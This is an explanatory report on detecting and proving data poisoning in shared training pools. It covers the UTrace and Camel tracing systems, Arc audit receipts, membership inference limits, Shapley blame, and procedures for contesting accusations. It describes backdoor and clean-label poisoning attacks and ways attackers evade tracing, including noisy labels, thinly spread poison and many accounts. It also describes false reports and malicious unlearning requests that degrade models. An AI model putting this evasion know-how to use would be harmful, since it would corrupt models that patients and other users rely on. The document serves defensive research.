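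Sorting also has to hide which photographs ranked highest, so the servers can't skip the rest. To save time, UTrace can first select 512 candidates from each contributor by dot product, which avoids division, a slow operation in MPC. It then computes cosines only for those. This shortcut did not pick out the poisoned samples in the tests on text, so Rose and colleagues used the full calculation there. The cause may be the weakness that Hammoudeh and Lowd found in dot products, which give scores that are too low to poison that a model has learned very well.

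### How often UTrace finds the right contributor

Rose and colleagues tested UTrace with ten attacks on photographs, film reviews and features of computer programs. In the main tests, ten contributors held almost equal shares of the data, and one to four were malicious. They set the accusation threshold using ordinary mistakes by clean models, so that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of contributors. They compared UTrace with a method that, like Camel, unlearns one contributor at a time. Camel is the only earlier system for tracing poison to contributors inside MPC.

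The table gives the share of malicious contributors that each method accused in eight of the tests.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Unlearning, one malicious | Unlearning, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs: visible patch | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs: visible patch with noisy labels | 99.5% | 95.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Photographs: mislabelled subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
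| Photographs: Witches' Brew (clean-label) | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Photographs: Sleeper Agent (clean-label) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
| Film reviews: inserted letter pairs | 82.8% | 33.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Programs: random features as trigger | 32.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Programs: influential features as trigger (clean-label) | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 5.9% |

UTrace's success against a visible patch doesn't extend to every simple backdoor. It found at least 95% of the contributors who put a patch on photographs, but only a third of those who put a fixed pattern into malware data, even when only one contributor was malicious. When the patch attack on photographs was run with 20 contributors instead of ten, UTrace caught 89% of the malicious contributors when there were two and 43% when there were eight.

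UTrace was better at ranking contributors than at flagging malicious ones. In the Witches' Brew tests it ranked a malicious contributor first every time, yet when four contributors were malicious it flagged none. Part of the reason may be that the researchers standardise the scores before applying the threshold. If they standardise across ten contributors, one high score among nine equal low ones lies 3 standard deviations above the mean, but four equally high scores among six equal low ones lie only about 1.2 above it. A hospital group could use the ranking to decide whom to question first. But the ranking alone can't support an accusation, because someone always ranks first, even when poisoning didn't cause the mistake.

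In the photograph tests, UTrace flagged innocent contributors at most about 0.4% of the time. For the visible patch, the unlearning method flagged up to 2.5% of innocent contributors, despite a threshold meant to keep this to 0.1%. These figures depend on the data being divided evenly among contributors. If the model makes an error on a photograph of a child's skin, the children's hospital probably holds the most similar training photographs, so its sound data could get the highest score. The group would need to measure how often innocent contributors are flagged in its own mix of hospitals before relying on the threshold.

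### Poison spread over several hospitals

Camel prepares one altered model per hospital, which has approximately unlearned that hospital's data. When someone reports a mistake on a photograph, Camel runs the photograph through all the altered models. If the mistake disappears only in the model that unlearned hospital B's data, B's data was responsible.

This can fail when hospitals B and C hold the same poison, because either copy keeps the backdoor working without the other. Rose and colleagues prove this for an idealised model that can fit the clean data and the poison equally well. Let L_c(θ) be the model's error on clean data, L_p(θ) its error on poisoned data, and α the clean share. Training minimises

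α L_c(θ) + (1 − α) L_p(θ)

If a model's parameters minimize the error on both the clean data and the poisoned data, they also minimize the error on any mixture of the two. Removing one of two hospitals that contributed poisoned data changes the mixture but not the best model, so even perfect retraining can fail to show that either hospital was responsible.

Camel's approximate unlearning is less vulnerable to copies because it trains the model to give every possible answer equal probability on the hospital's data, instead of just leaving the data out. Suppose four hospitals contribute equal amounts of the same poison, the model always gives the attacker's answer to stickered photographs, and there are ten possible answers. When Camel unlearns one hospital's data, it trains the model to give each answer equal probability on a quarter of the stickered photographs. The probability of the attacker's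 answer then falls visibly, from 1 to about 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775.

An attacker can reduce that change by giving many stickered photographs random labels. If the model originally gives the attacker's answer with a probability of only 0.2, unlearning one hospital lowers the probability to 0.175, a drop that is easy to mistake for noise. The noisy-label attack in the table defeated the unlearning method this way. UTrace is less affected because, for a given model, a photograph's similarity score doesn't depend on how many copies other hospitals hold.

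Both systems need many hours of preparation on top of the training itself. For CIFAR-10's tiny images, UTrace's preparation took 374 hours when the protocol only had to withstand servers that try to read what they shouldn't, and 1,372 hours when it also had to withstand servers that cheat. Camel's took 696 and 2,734 hours, respectively. Large medical scans would take far longer.

The hospitals incur this overhead only once, and each trace is then fairly quick on a fast local network. UTrace took 44 to 48 seconds with the weaker protection and 187 to 217 seconds with the stronger. Camel took 27 seconds with the stronger protection because it only has to run the photograph through one model per hospital. When the researchers simulated servers far apart, a trace with UTrace took between 105 and 374 minutes, because MPC needs many rounds of messages. That delay is acceptable for investigating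 a misdiagnosis but too long for checking every answer.

### Auditing the data that actually trained the model

A trace is of little use if a hospital can secretly replace its records before the investigation. UTrace avoids this problem by saving gradients during training, but other audits need the records themselves. Somebody could also invent a mistake to frame a hospital. Rose and colleagues assume that people who report mistakes are honest and suggest commitments as a remedy.

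*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, which uses commitments to connect training, use and audit. During training, Arc produces a short cryptographic receipt that links the model to the hospitals' data. When a clinic later submits a photograph, Arc adds the photograph and the model's answer to the receipt, and the clinic keeps it. To request an audit, the clinic presents the receipt. The hospitals and the model's owner supply their data and model again in hidden form, and the MPC servers check that everything matches the receipt before running the audit.

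A hospital that has swapped its stickered photographs for clean ones will fail this check. If a server sabotages the audit to protect somebody, the other servers can identify the saboteur. The clinic can't demand an audit of an answer the model never gave. In tests by Lycklama and colleagues, their method of checking data against commitments was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tried. The scheme also suits a model with many users, because each user stores only a short receipt.

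A receipt can't show that the data was sound. If a hospital commits to mislabelled photographs, Arc will audit them with the wrong labels. Arc also requires the hospitals to keep their original records so that they can supply them again. A group that expects deletions would do better to have the servers commit to UTrace's saved gradients during training and check a later trace against those. Proving that the training itself followed the agreed procedure, or that a deletion took place, requires further cryptography.

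### Trusted hardware

The hospitals could avoid most of this overhead by sending encrypted records to a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave. This is a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that the computer's owner and operating system can't read it. Intel and AMD make server processors with this feature, and Nvidia offers a version for its graphics chips.

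Before sending anything, each hospital asks for an attestation. The processor computes a hash of the program in the enclave and signs it with a key the manufacturer has certified. The hospitals compare this hash with the hash of the program they have all inspected. If the two match, they send the decryption keys for their records directly to the enclave. The program can then decrypt the photographs and apply any method from the earlier sections, including duplicate checks, activation clustering and gradient scores, at close to normal speed. It releases only the results the hospitals agreed on.

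MPC protects the records as long as enough of the server operators refuse to collude. With an enclave, the hospitals have to trust the manufacturer's design and signing keys instead, and a single flaw can expose everyone's data. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack read secrets from Intel's SGX enclaves, including keys used for attestation. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer pass as a protected one. Enclaves can also leak information through the timing of calculations or the pattern of memory accesses, even though the memory is encrypted. Whoever houses the machine can physically tamper with it, so the group should not keep it at a hospital under suspicion.

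Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether its input is true or complete. The operator can still switch off the machine, withhold one hospital's records or, unless the program guards against it, restart the program from an old saved state. Hospitals can reduce these risks by having the program publish a commitment to every batch of records it receives, so each hospital can confirm that its batch was included.

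### What one score can give away

Even a check that returns only pass or fail reveals something about the data. Chang and colleagues describe a medical study in which one participant is not allowed to learn the average effectiveness of a drug in another's data. The participant can still find it by asking whether it is close to 0.01, then 0.02, and so on. If the group also allowed questions such as "Is it above 0.5?", seven would be enough to find the value to the nearest hundredth. Chang and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tests or keeping a list of permitted ones. A test that the average age is below 150, for example, reveals nothing sensitive.

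UTrace withholds the scores of individual photographs because they could show whether a particular patient's photograph was in the training data. One score per hospital reveals less, but someone could still use it to find out. Suppose someone has a patient's photograph, which the model labels "melanoma", and falsely reports that label as a mistake. If a hospital trained on the same photograph with the same label, the two gradients are identical and their cosine is 1, the highest possible value. With k = 1, that hospital's score would jump to 1. With k = 32, if the other 31 top cosines average 0.3, the match raises the score only from 0.3 to about 0.32. A small k therefore makes it easier to detect a handful of poisoned photographs, but also easier to learn whether a patient's photograph was in the training data.

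A score can also reveal what a hospital specialises in. If the same hospital always ranks first for reports about a rare disease, it probably treats most of the cases. Arc does not fully prevent people from probing for this, because they can submit a photograph to the model, obtain a genuine receipt and then request an audit.

The finished model may already reveal some of the contributions. *SRATTA* (2023) presents an attack on federated learning that recovers training samples from the combined models alone and groups those from the same participant, even with secure aggregation. It applies to models whose first layer connects every input to every unit, which is common for tables of patient data but less so for photographs. The groups aren't labeled by hospital, but if a prober ran a trace on one recovered sample and a hospital's score stood out, the whole group could be linked to that hospital.

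The hospitals can make probing harder by limiting how many traces each user may request, recording every request, and publishing only the names of contributors above the threshold. Lycklama and colleagues likewise advise choosing audits whose output acceptably balances privacy and usefulness. A named hospital will want to see its own score and the others' scores, but a prober would want the same figures. The group could show the scores to an independent examiner bound by medical confidentiality instead of publishing them.

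## What does it take to prove that a contribution is contaminated?

Suppose the hospitals trace the model's mistake on the stickered melanoma to one member's data, and that member replies that its photographs are genuine and its labels correct. Its doctors put a yellow sticker beside every mole they have examined and found harmless, so that colleagues don't photograph it again. The model learned to treat the sticker as a sign of a harmless mole, so the hospital's data caused the mistake, but nobody falsified a record or meant harm.

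An accusation against a contributor can contain four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a developer trained the model on the contributor's data, that the data is false or manipulated, that the data caused the model's fault, and that the contributor meant harm.

### Use, falsity, cause and intent

Anyone who holds the training files can check directly whether a contribution was used, by searching for the data or comparing hashes. In a private pool, the hospitals can check this against commitments they made before training. A retrieval system can log which documents it passed to the model. Someone outside the company that trained the model usually has none of these records and must infer use from the model's behaviour, which is much harder.

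Evidence that data is false comes from outside the model. A biopsy can show that a mole labelled "harmless" was a melanoma, and a second radiologist can read a scan without seeing the first one's label. An examiner can use responsibility scores to decide which photographs to check first, but a high score can't replace the biopsy. Clean-label poisoning is harder to prove because the labels are correct, so the examiner has to look for manipulation, perhaps by comparing each photograph with the original file from the hospital's camera. No such comparison is possible for Phantom Transfer, where an answer such as "59°" is true and unaltered. The evidence would have to come from records of how the contributor produced the answers, or from a small model trained on the whole contribution.

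Proving that a contribution caused a fault requires retraining the model without it, and a gradient score only estimates the result. Rose and colleagues state that their score assumes the gradients of sound samples don't align closely enough with the fault to produce it. That assumption fails for the hospital with the stickers, because its sound photographs taught the model the association that led to the mistake. Data can also be false without having caused any known fault, and a curator has good reason to delete a forged scan before it does any damage.

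Evidence of intent has to come from what people did, because the trained model doesn't contain any. If a broken export script and a saboteur produce the same wrong labels, they also produce the same model. It looks suspicious if someone edits a Wikipedia article minutes before the snapshot, or if 20 new accounts upload overlapping files on the same day. Access logs and messages may show who was responsible, which matters because the name on a contribution can belong to someone whose login was stolen.

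### How many of the accused are guilty?

Suppose an open dataset has 10,000 contributors, 10 of them malicious, and a test catches 95% of malicious contributors but wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones. On average, the test flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 malicious contributors and 9,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10 innocent ones. Despite the low false positive rate, a flagged contributor is slightly more likely to be innocent than malicious.

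The general formula is

P(malicious | flagged) = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of contributors who are malicious, t the share of them that the test catches, and f the false positive rate. In this example the result is 49%. If only one of the 10,000 contributors were malicious, it would be 9%. In a group of ten hospitals with one malicious member, it would be 99%. The investigator seldom knows π, so the same flag could be strong evidence or very weak evidence.

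The false positive rate may also be higher in practice than the nominal rate, as it was for the unlearning method tested alongside UTrace. At that method's worst rate, 2.5%, the test in the example would flag about 250 innocent contributors, and fewer than 4% of those flagged would be guilty. Even at the nominal 0.1%, if a curator traced 100 separate faults and the errors were independent, about 950 innocent contributors would be flagged at least once.

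A second test helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the 9.5 malicious contributors flagged, about nine would also fail the second test, while only 0.01 innocent contributors would be expected to fail both. But two tests of the same model are rarely independent. The hospital with the stickers could fail a gradient test and an unlearning test for the same innocent reason. A biopsy is better corroboration because its errors don't depend on the model.

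### When two contributors hold the same poison

Suppose hospitals B and C each hold enough poisoned data to plant the backdoor alone. Retraining without one contributor at a time then wrongly clears both, because the backdoor remains whichever one is removed. Rose and colleagues proved this weakness for an idealised model. Courts face the same problem when two fires merge and destroy a house that either fire would have destroyed alone.

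Suppose a backdoor forms whenever the training data contains at least 250 poisoned photographs. The table shows the outcome of three ways of dividing those photographs. Its last column gives Shapley values, which are one way to share out the blame.

| Poisoned photographs | Retrained without B | Retrained without C | Retrained without both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B has 300, C has 300 | Fault remains | Fault remains | Fault gone | B ½, C ½ |
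| B has 150, C has 150 | Fault gone | Fault gone | Fault gone | B ½, C ½ |
| B has 300, C has 100 | Fault gone | Fault remains | Fault gone | B 1, C 0 |

Showing that C didn't cause the fault doesn't show that its data is clean. If C has only 100 poisoned photographs and B has 300, C's photographs made no difference to this model, but they could complete a backdoor in the next one if another contributor adds 150 more.

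Real models behave similarly. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers removed a random half of the poisoned images and retrained the model, but a simple patch backdoor survived. Removing all the poisoned images eliminated it.

An investigator can instead remove contributors in groups. With ten contributors, testing every group of up to four takes 385 retrained models. With 10,000 contributors, testing the pairs alone would take nearly 50 million. Searching by halves takes far fewer training runs. The investigator trains a model on half of the contributors, keeps that half if the fault appears and the other half if it doesn't, and repeats. If one of the 10,000 supplied enough poisoned data to cause the fault alone, about 14 runs will find that contributor. The investigator then removes that contributor and starts again, until a model trained on everyone left no longer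 shows the fault. Finding ten such contributors would take roughly 150 runs.

This search can miss poison that an attacker has spread thinly. If ten accounts hold 30 poisoned photographs each and five accounts fall in each half, each half has only 150, too few to cause the fault. Group results can also implicate innocent contributors. If the fault disappears when the investigator removes B, C and D together, D may have had nothing to do with it.

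Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Imagine that the hospitals join the pool one at a time in random order, and the investigator retrains the model after each arrival. The hospital whose data makes the fault appear takes the blame for that order. Its Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which it takes the blame:

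φ_i = Σ_{S⊆N∖{i}} [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here N is the set of all n hospitals, and S is any group that doesn't include hospital i. The value v(S) is 1 if a model trained on S's data shows the fault and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction with factorials is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. When B and C each have 300 poisoned photographs, whichever arrives first raises v from 0 to 1, so each has a value of ½.

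Computing the values exactly requires a model for every possible group, which means 64 models for six hospitals and more than a million for 20. An investigator can estimate the values from a random sample of orders, but each order requires several training runs, and chance differences between runs add noise. The exact calculation is practical for a retrieval pool because five retrieved documents form only 32 groups. The operator can ask the question once with each group, or a few times if the model's answers vary.

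Unlike one-at-a-time removal, Shapley values don't clear both B and C. But an attacker can lower the value of each of its accounts by opening more of them. If 100 accounts each hold enough poison to cause the fault, each has a value of 1/100, which might fall below any threshold for action. Shapley values also measure only cause, so the hospital with the stickers has a value of 1 if no other hospital uses them.

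### Can a model reveal what it was trained on?

A clinic whose patient records were stolen may want to know whether a company trained a model on them. If the company keeps its training data secret, the clinic can examine only the model. It can try membership inference, which estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training data. The simplest version measures the model's loss on the record and treats an unusually low loss as a sign that the model was trained on it.

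Deciding what counts as unusually low requires a comparison. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody outside the company can make the right one for a large commercial model. They define the false positive rate as

FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | f trained without x]

where x is the document, f the model, T(f, x) the measurement, such as the loss, and S the range of results that the test counts as evidence of use. The probability refers to many models trained without x but otherwise in the same way. The clinic can't train such models because it doesn't know the company's other data or its exact procedure, and could hardly afford the computing anyway.

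Researchers have therefore measured false positives on other documents that the model hasn't seen. Zhang and colleagues give an example of how this can fail. Suppose a model trained without document x has an even chance of giving it a loss of 0 or 1, but always gives other unseen documents a loss of 1. A test that treats any loss below 0.5 as evidence of use would be wrong about x half the time, but its false positive rate on the other documents would be zero.

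Choosing the other documents carefully doesn't solve the problem. Articles published after the company collected its data mention new events, so even a program that never uses the model can tell them from older ones. Articles from just before and just after the collection date are more alike, but a test based on them covers only a few weeks of material. The announced collection date may also be inaccurate, or the company may have copied a given website long before it.

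An author could compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but once a text is published, other web pages discuss it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan pages about him. For a fair comparison, all those pages would have to be about Leo Osborne instead.

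### Evidence prepared in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, of which the random marker, or canary, has the clearest guarantee. Suppose a publisher draws one string at random from a list of 1,000, hides it in the code of a web page and keeps the other 999 unpublished. It later measures a model's loss on all 1,000. If the company didn't train on the page, the model has no connection with the draw, so the published string is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss. The chance that it ranks among the k lowest is at most k/1,000. For a list X of any size,

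FPR ≤ k/|X|

where |X| is the number of strings on the list. If the published string ranks first out of 1,000, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%, and the publisher hasn't had to train any models. The string has to be meaningless so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. The publisher should also commit to the whole list beforehand. Otherwise it could wait until the model is available and fill the list with strings on which the model does badly.

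A watermark spreads the marker over a whole text by slightly favouring certain words chosen with a secret random key. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected traces of a watermark in a model when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. The third kind of evidence, word-for-word reproduction, needs no preparation. If a short prompt makes a model reproduce a long, distinctive passage exactly, coincidence is very unlikely because so many other continuations were possible. A summary of a book is much weaker evidence, since the model may have learned the plot from reviews.

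Newer marking systems are designed to work with small collections. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes invisible marks meant to let an owner detect, from a model's answers alone, that a developer fine-tuned it on tens of marked documents. *RepoMark* (2025) marks program code without changing what the program does, and is intended for repositories of 10 to 50 files. Both are designed to strictly limit the chance of a false accusation. A poisoner has no reason to mark poisoned data, but a curator could add a different marker to each contribution before distributing the pool.

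A developer can also provide evidence of which data it used. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer commit to its dataset before fine-tuning and then prove cryptographically that the model came from that data.

### What a proper comparison shows

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model trained on a set of inserted documents with one trained on the same data without them, which outsiders normally can't do. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the training data and its order. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the training but inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The institute's own model served as the comparison.

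The main analysis covered 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. In 85% of these pairs, the inserted document's probability rose more, relative to the comparison model, than its partner's did. But a test with a false positive rate of 1% detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Fewer than 1% of the documents flagged by this test would actually have been in the training data if one candidate in 500 had been in it, compared with 79% if half of the candidates had been. Without a comparison model, none of the tests detected more than 1.6% of the inserted documents.

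The test's accuracy depended on the kind of document and how often the model was trained on it. With a separate threshold for each source, the test detected 52% of posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of full-length papers from arXiv, a research archive. It detected about 79% of arXiv papers inserted eight times, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

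The test became much stronger when it used several documents from the same source. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting use at a 5% false positive rate. The test needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained on the same data in a different order, but 87 when the comparison was the model from before this training stage. Testing a whole contribution can therefore succeed where testing each document separately fails. A curator could prepare for such a test by withholding a random sample of each large contribution, but would still need a suitable comparison model.

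Even arXiv papers that the researchers had not inserted became more probable, by 0.042 in average log probability per token, apparently because the model had read so many other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper added only another 0.023. An investigator without matched papers for comparison could easily mistake exposure to similar papers for use of a particular one. Banaei and colleagues thus supply the missing measurement for an open model, but Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies to a commercial model whose training outsiders cannot repeat.

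Near-copies cause even larger errors. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 200 news articles that other websites had reprinted with small changes. They fine-tuned many instances of a language model on different selections of the articles and their near-copies, then tested whether each model had been fine-tuned on a given article. They set the test to a false positive rate of 1% using models fine-tuned on neither the article nor its near-copies. When a model had been fine-tuned on an article's near-copies but not the article itself, the test wrongly flagged the article 99.7% of the time.

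If 10% of the documents that a model hasn't seen have near-copies in its training data, the overall false positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 10.9%. Removing close duplicates before training didn't solve this, because looser copies still caused errors. The test did reliably show whether the model had seen some version of the article. If 40 websites carry the same false story, a positive result would support removing every copy but wouldn't show which website's copy the developer used.

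An accused developer can exploit this weakness. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a developer who discredits an auditor in court by showing how often the test flags records that were not used in training but resemble ones that were. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that outsiders can also plant data that makes such tests implicate an honest developer.

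*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) addresses the base-rate problem. Its method works with existing membership tests and guarantees a limit on the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged records that were flagged wrongly. That share was about half in the example with 10,000 contributors. But a test can meet such a limit by flagging almost nothing. When Banaei and colleagues applied a standard 5% limit to their main test, it identified no documents, even when half of the candidates had been in the training data.

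### Matching the proof to the remedy

A curator can quarantine suspect data, which keeps it out of new training runs and search results during an investigation. The curator can also delete the data or ban the contributor from adding more. It seems reasonable to require more proof for deletion than for quarantine, and more still for a ban, because mistakes at each step do more harm and are harder to reverse.

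Let p be the probability that the data is contaminated, H the harm that the remedy would prevent if it is, and C the harm done by the remedy if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile if pH > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + H)

Suppose H is 100 units. If quarantining sound data does 1 unit of harm, a probability of contamination of about 1% is enough to justify it. If deleting sound data does 150 units of harm, the curator should be at least 60% sure before deleting, and if excluding an innocent contributor does 900, at least 90% sure before excluding. Each flagged contributor in the base-rate example had a 49% chance of being malicious. By these figures, the curator should quarantine all their data but not yet delete any of it or exclude anyone.

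The remedies also require different evidence. A high score is enough for quarantine, just as Zhang and colleagues accept weak membership tests for shortening a list before a more demanding check. To delete data, the curator needs evidence that the data is false, manipulated, unlawful or retracted, but doesn't have to prove that it caused a fault or that anyone meant harm. Permanent exclusion requires evidence about the contributor's conduct. The hospital with the stickers could reasonably face a short quarantine, then crop the stickers out of its photographs and return the cropped photographs to the pool.

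A low standard of proof for quarantine is risky because quarantine can do serious harm. A drug-safety warning that stays out of a search index for a week may be missing when doctors need it. Quarantining the largest hospital's records during training would lower the model's accuracy as much as expelling the hospital. A low standard also lets someone get a rival's data quarantined by reporting invented faults. Without a deadline, quarantine has the same effect as deletion but requires less evidence. The low standard is therefore defensible only if the quarantine is short and the contributor can contest it.

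The percentages are also less precise than they look, because nobody knows how many contributors are malicious, and H and C are guesses. A rule about kinds of evidence would be easier to apply. For example, a curator could delete nothing on scores alone and require at least one finding from outside the model, such as a biopsy, an original file or a retraction notice. This rule would sometimes protect poison like Phantom Transfer, which leaves little to find outside the model. The curator could make an exception if a model trained on the contribution alone repeatedly shows the fault and one trained on comparable data doesn't.

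The amount of harm can matter more than the choice of remedy. If contaminated data could cause a model to recommend fatal doses, H might be 10,000 instead of 100, and the threshold for deletion would fall from 60% to about 1.5%. The curator can also lower C by keeping a sealed copy, so that a mistaken deletion can be reversed. Keeping a copy isn't an option for images of child abuse, but a match with the hash of a known image is already strong proof.

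Requiring proof of intent for every exclusion would help careful poisoners most. They could submit clean-label poison three times, have each batch deleted, and remain members because nobody could prove a motive. A hospital that never repairs its faulty export script does similar damage unintentionally. A curator can deal with both by suspending contributors whose data repeatedly fails checks and readmitting them once they have fixed the cause. The suspension notice needs to state only which data failed and why. Accusing a contributor of sabotage would require proof of intent, and Rose and colleagues warn that a false accusation can have legal consequences for an innocent contributor.

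## How can an accusation be contested, and what stops false ones?

Removing sound data can damage a shared pool as much as adding bad data. A drug company can't delete a safety warning from a regulator's website, but it can falsely report the warning as poisoned data to the operator of a medical search assistant. If the operator believes the report and removes the warning, the assistant starts giving patients wrong answers, even though the company planted no documents. A censor could report accounts of a massacre in the same way, and a data seller could report a competitor's files.

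### When the reported answer was correct

Tracing tools for retrieval pools offer little protection against false accusations because they treat the report as true. In Zhang and colleagues' RAGForensics, for example, the judge checks only whether a document pushes the model towards the reported answer, not whether that answer is false.

Suppose the assistant correctly tells a patient that a drug can damage the liver, and the manufacturer reports the answer as false. If the assistant had retrieved five documents, the judge should reach these verdicts:

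| Document | Pushes towards "it can damage the liver" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's warning | Yes | Poisoned |
| Report of a clinical trial | Yes | Poisoned |
| Hospital leaflet | Yes | Poisoned |
| Manufacturer's brochure, which calls the drug safe | No | Sound |
| Dosage table | No | Sound |

RAGForensics flags the documents from the regulator, the trial's authors and the hospital, and leaves the brochure in the pool. It would then remove any replacement that mentions liver damage, so the pool loses more sound documents as more sources confirm the fact.

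Repeating the question after the removal wouldn't help, although RAGForensics uses this check to recognise errors that nobody planted. The assistant would probably rely on the brochure and answer that the drug is safe, so the check would wrongly identify the removed documents as poison. It would clear them only if the model had learned about the liver damage in training. But operators build retrieval pools largely to supply facts that the model hasn't learned, such as new warnings and internal rules.

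Other tools have the same weakness. Cui and Liu treat every flagged answer as an error, and they exclude deliberately false reports from the attacks they consider. *TracLLM* (2025) traces a model's output to parts of a long input and presents finding the texts behind a correct answer as another use. An operator therefore has to check that the reported answer is false before starting a trace. Checking the regulator's website would settle the liver question in minutes. If no outside source can settle whether an answer is false, the operator can ask the documents' contributors to respond before removing anything.

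### Proving that the model gave the answer

A reporter can also invent an answer that the model never gave. UTrace assumes honest reporters, and Rose and colleagues suggest commitments as a defence against anyone who tries to frame a contributor or overload the service with requests.

The operator of a search assistant could apply the idea like this. For every answer, its software computes

c = H(question, documents, answer, time, r)

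where H is a cryptographic hash and r is a random number that stops outsiders from guessing the contents. The operator signs c and gives the user c, the signature and r. If the user later reports the answer, an examiner recomputes c from the reported exchange and the operator's log, then checks the signature. Because any change would alter c, the user can't invent an answer and the operator can't quietly replace a document in the log.

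Arc, the auditing system that Lycklama and colleagues designed for hidden data, also penalises false requests. The servers mark a reporter as malicious if the reporter's photograph or answer doesn't match the receipt, or if the reporter requests a type of audit that isn't on an agreed list. Even if a reporter colludes with the model's owner and every server that computes its answers, the reporter can only request an audit of an answer the model really gives.

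A valid receipt doesn't show that the answer was wrong or that the photograph is real. A hospital could retouch a photograph until the model misjudges it, collect a genuine receipt and report the mistake, hoping that the trace will point to a rival. Contributors may also be able to influence the tracing scores. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) presents an attack that manipulates each participant's measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy. That attack concerns credit, but tracing methods use similar scores to assign blame. A hospital group can make such manipulation harder by requiring the original camera file and a biopsy result, and by never accusing a member over a single reported mistake.

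### Deletion requests that damage the model

A contributor may have a legal right to withdraw its own data, and a malicious one can abuse that right to damage the model. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked common unlearning methods that adjust a model until it does badly on the images it should forget. These methods assume the images were in the training set. The researchers instead submitted images altered so that the same adjustment would ruin the model's answers on everything else.

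The attacks needed batches of only 10 to 100 images. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing is right 10% of the time, the worst attack reduced the model's accuracy to 3.6%. Attackers who could only measure the model's errors on images of their choice still reduced it to 8.5%. The researchers then tested six ways of detecting malicious requests whose images differed only slightly from real training images. None stopped these requests without also blocking many valid ones.

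*Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) describes a stricter check, in which the developer keeps a hash of every training item and rejects deletion requests for items that don't match. This blocks requests based on altered images, but it also turns away an honest contributor who has kept only a resized copy. It can't stop malicious requests to delete genuine training data. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) reports that hostile requests can significantly degrade classifiers even without advanced attacks.

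Retraining the model without the named items protects it against accusations about invented items, because deleting an image that was never in the training set changes nothing. If retraining costs too much, the developer can at least test the altered model before releasing it and keep the old version in case accuracy collapses. Neither precaution restores what the model loses when someone exercises a right to withdraw sound data.

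### Four working procedures

Wikipedia, software security, scientific publishing and European law all have procedures for disputed material. The main procedure in software security concerns Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of software flaws. The European Union's Digital Services Act regulates how online services handle complaints about content.

| Procedure | Who decides | What the accused sees | The item meanwhile |
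|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia revert | Any editor, with administrators stepping in if a quarrel continues | The full edit history, usually with a short reason | The earlier text returns, and the contested text stays in the history |
| Wikipedia deletion discussion | Usually an administrator, after about a week of debate | The nomination and every argument | The article normally stays up with a notice |
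| CVE dispute | The organisation responsible for the entry, then bodies above it | The public entry and its references | The entry stays up and may carry a "disputed" tag |
| Journal retraction | The editor, often after the author's institution has investigated | Usually the allegation, with a chance to reply | The paper stays up, sometimes with an "expression of concern" |
| Digital Services Act | The online service, then an outside body or a court | The reasons for the decision, but seldom the complainant's name | The service may remove the item at once and keep it down during an appeal |

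AI data pools use only parts of these procedures today. Wikipedia's rules protect training corpora indirectly because its articles go into them. Hugging Face and GitHub, which host public datasets and code, accept removal notices. The Act's rules on notices and reasons apply to hosting services with users in the EU, so they can cover a website that hosts datasets, but they don't automatically cover a company that assembles its own corpus. CVE disputes and journal retractions are only analogies. Neither RAGForensics nor UTrace includes a step for the accused to reply.

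Wikipedia's revert is a good model for quarantine because it takes seconds and is just as easy to undo. In a deletion discussion, the person who closes it is supposed to weigh the arguments instead of counting votes, which makes fake accounts less useful. Editors who think the decision was wrong can ask for a deletion review, and administrators can restore the article. People still abuse the process. In 2015, Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts linked to a scheme that charged businesses to publish articles and protect them from deletion.

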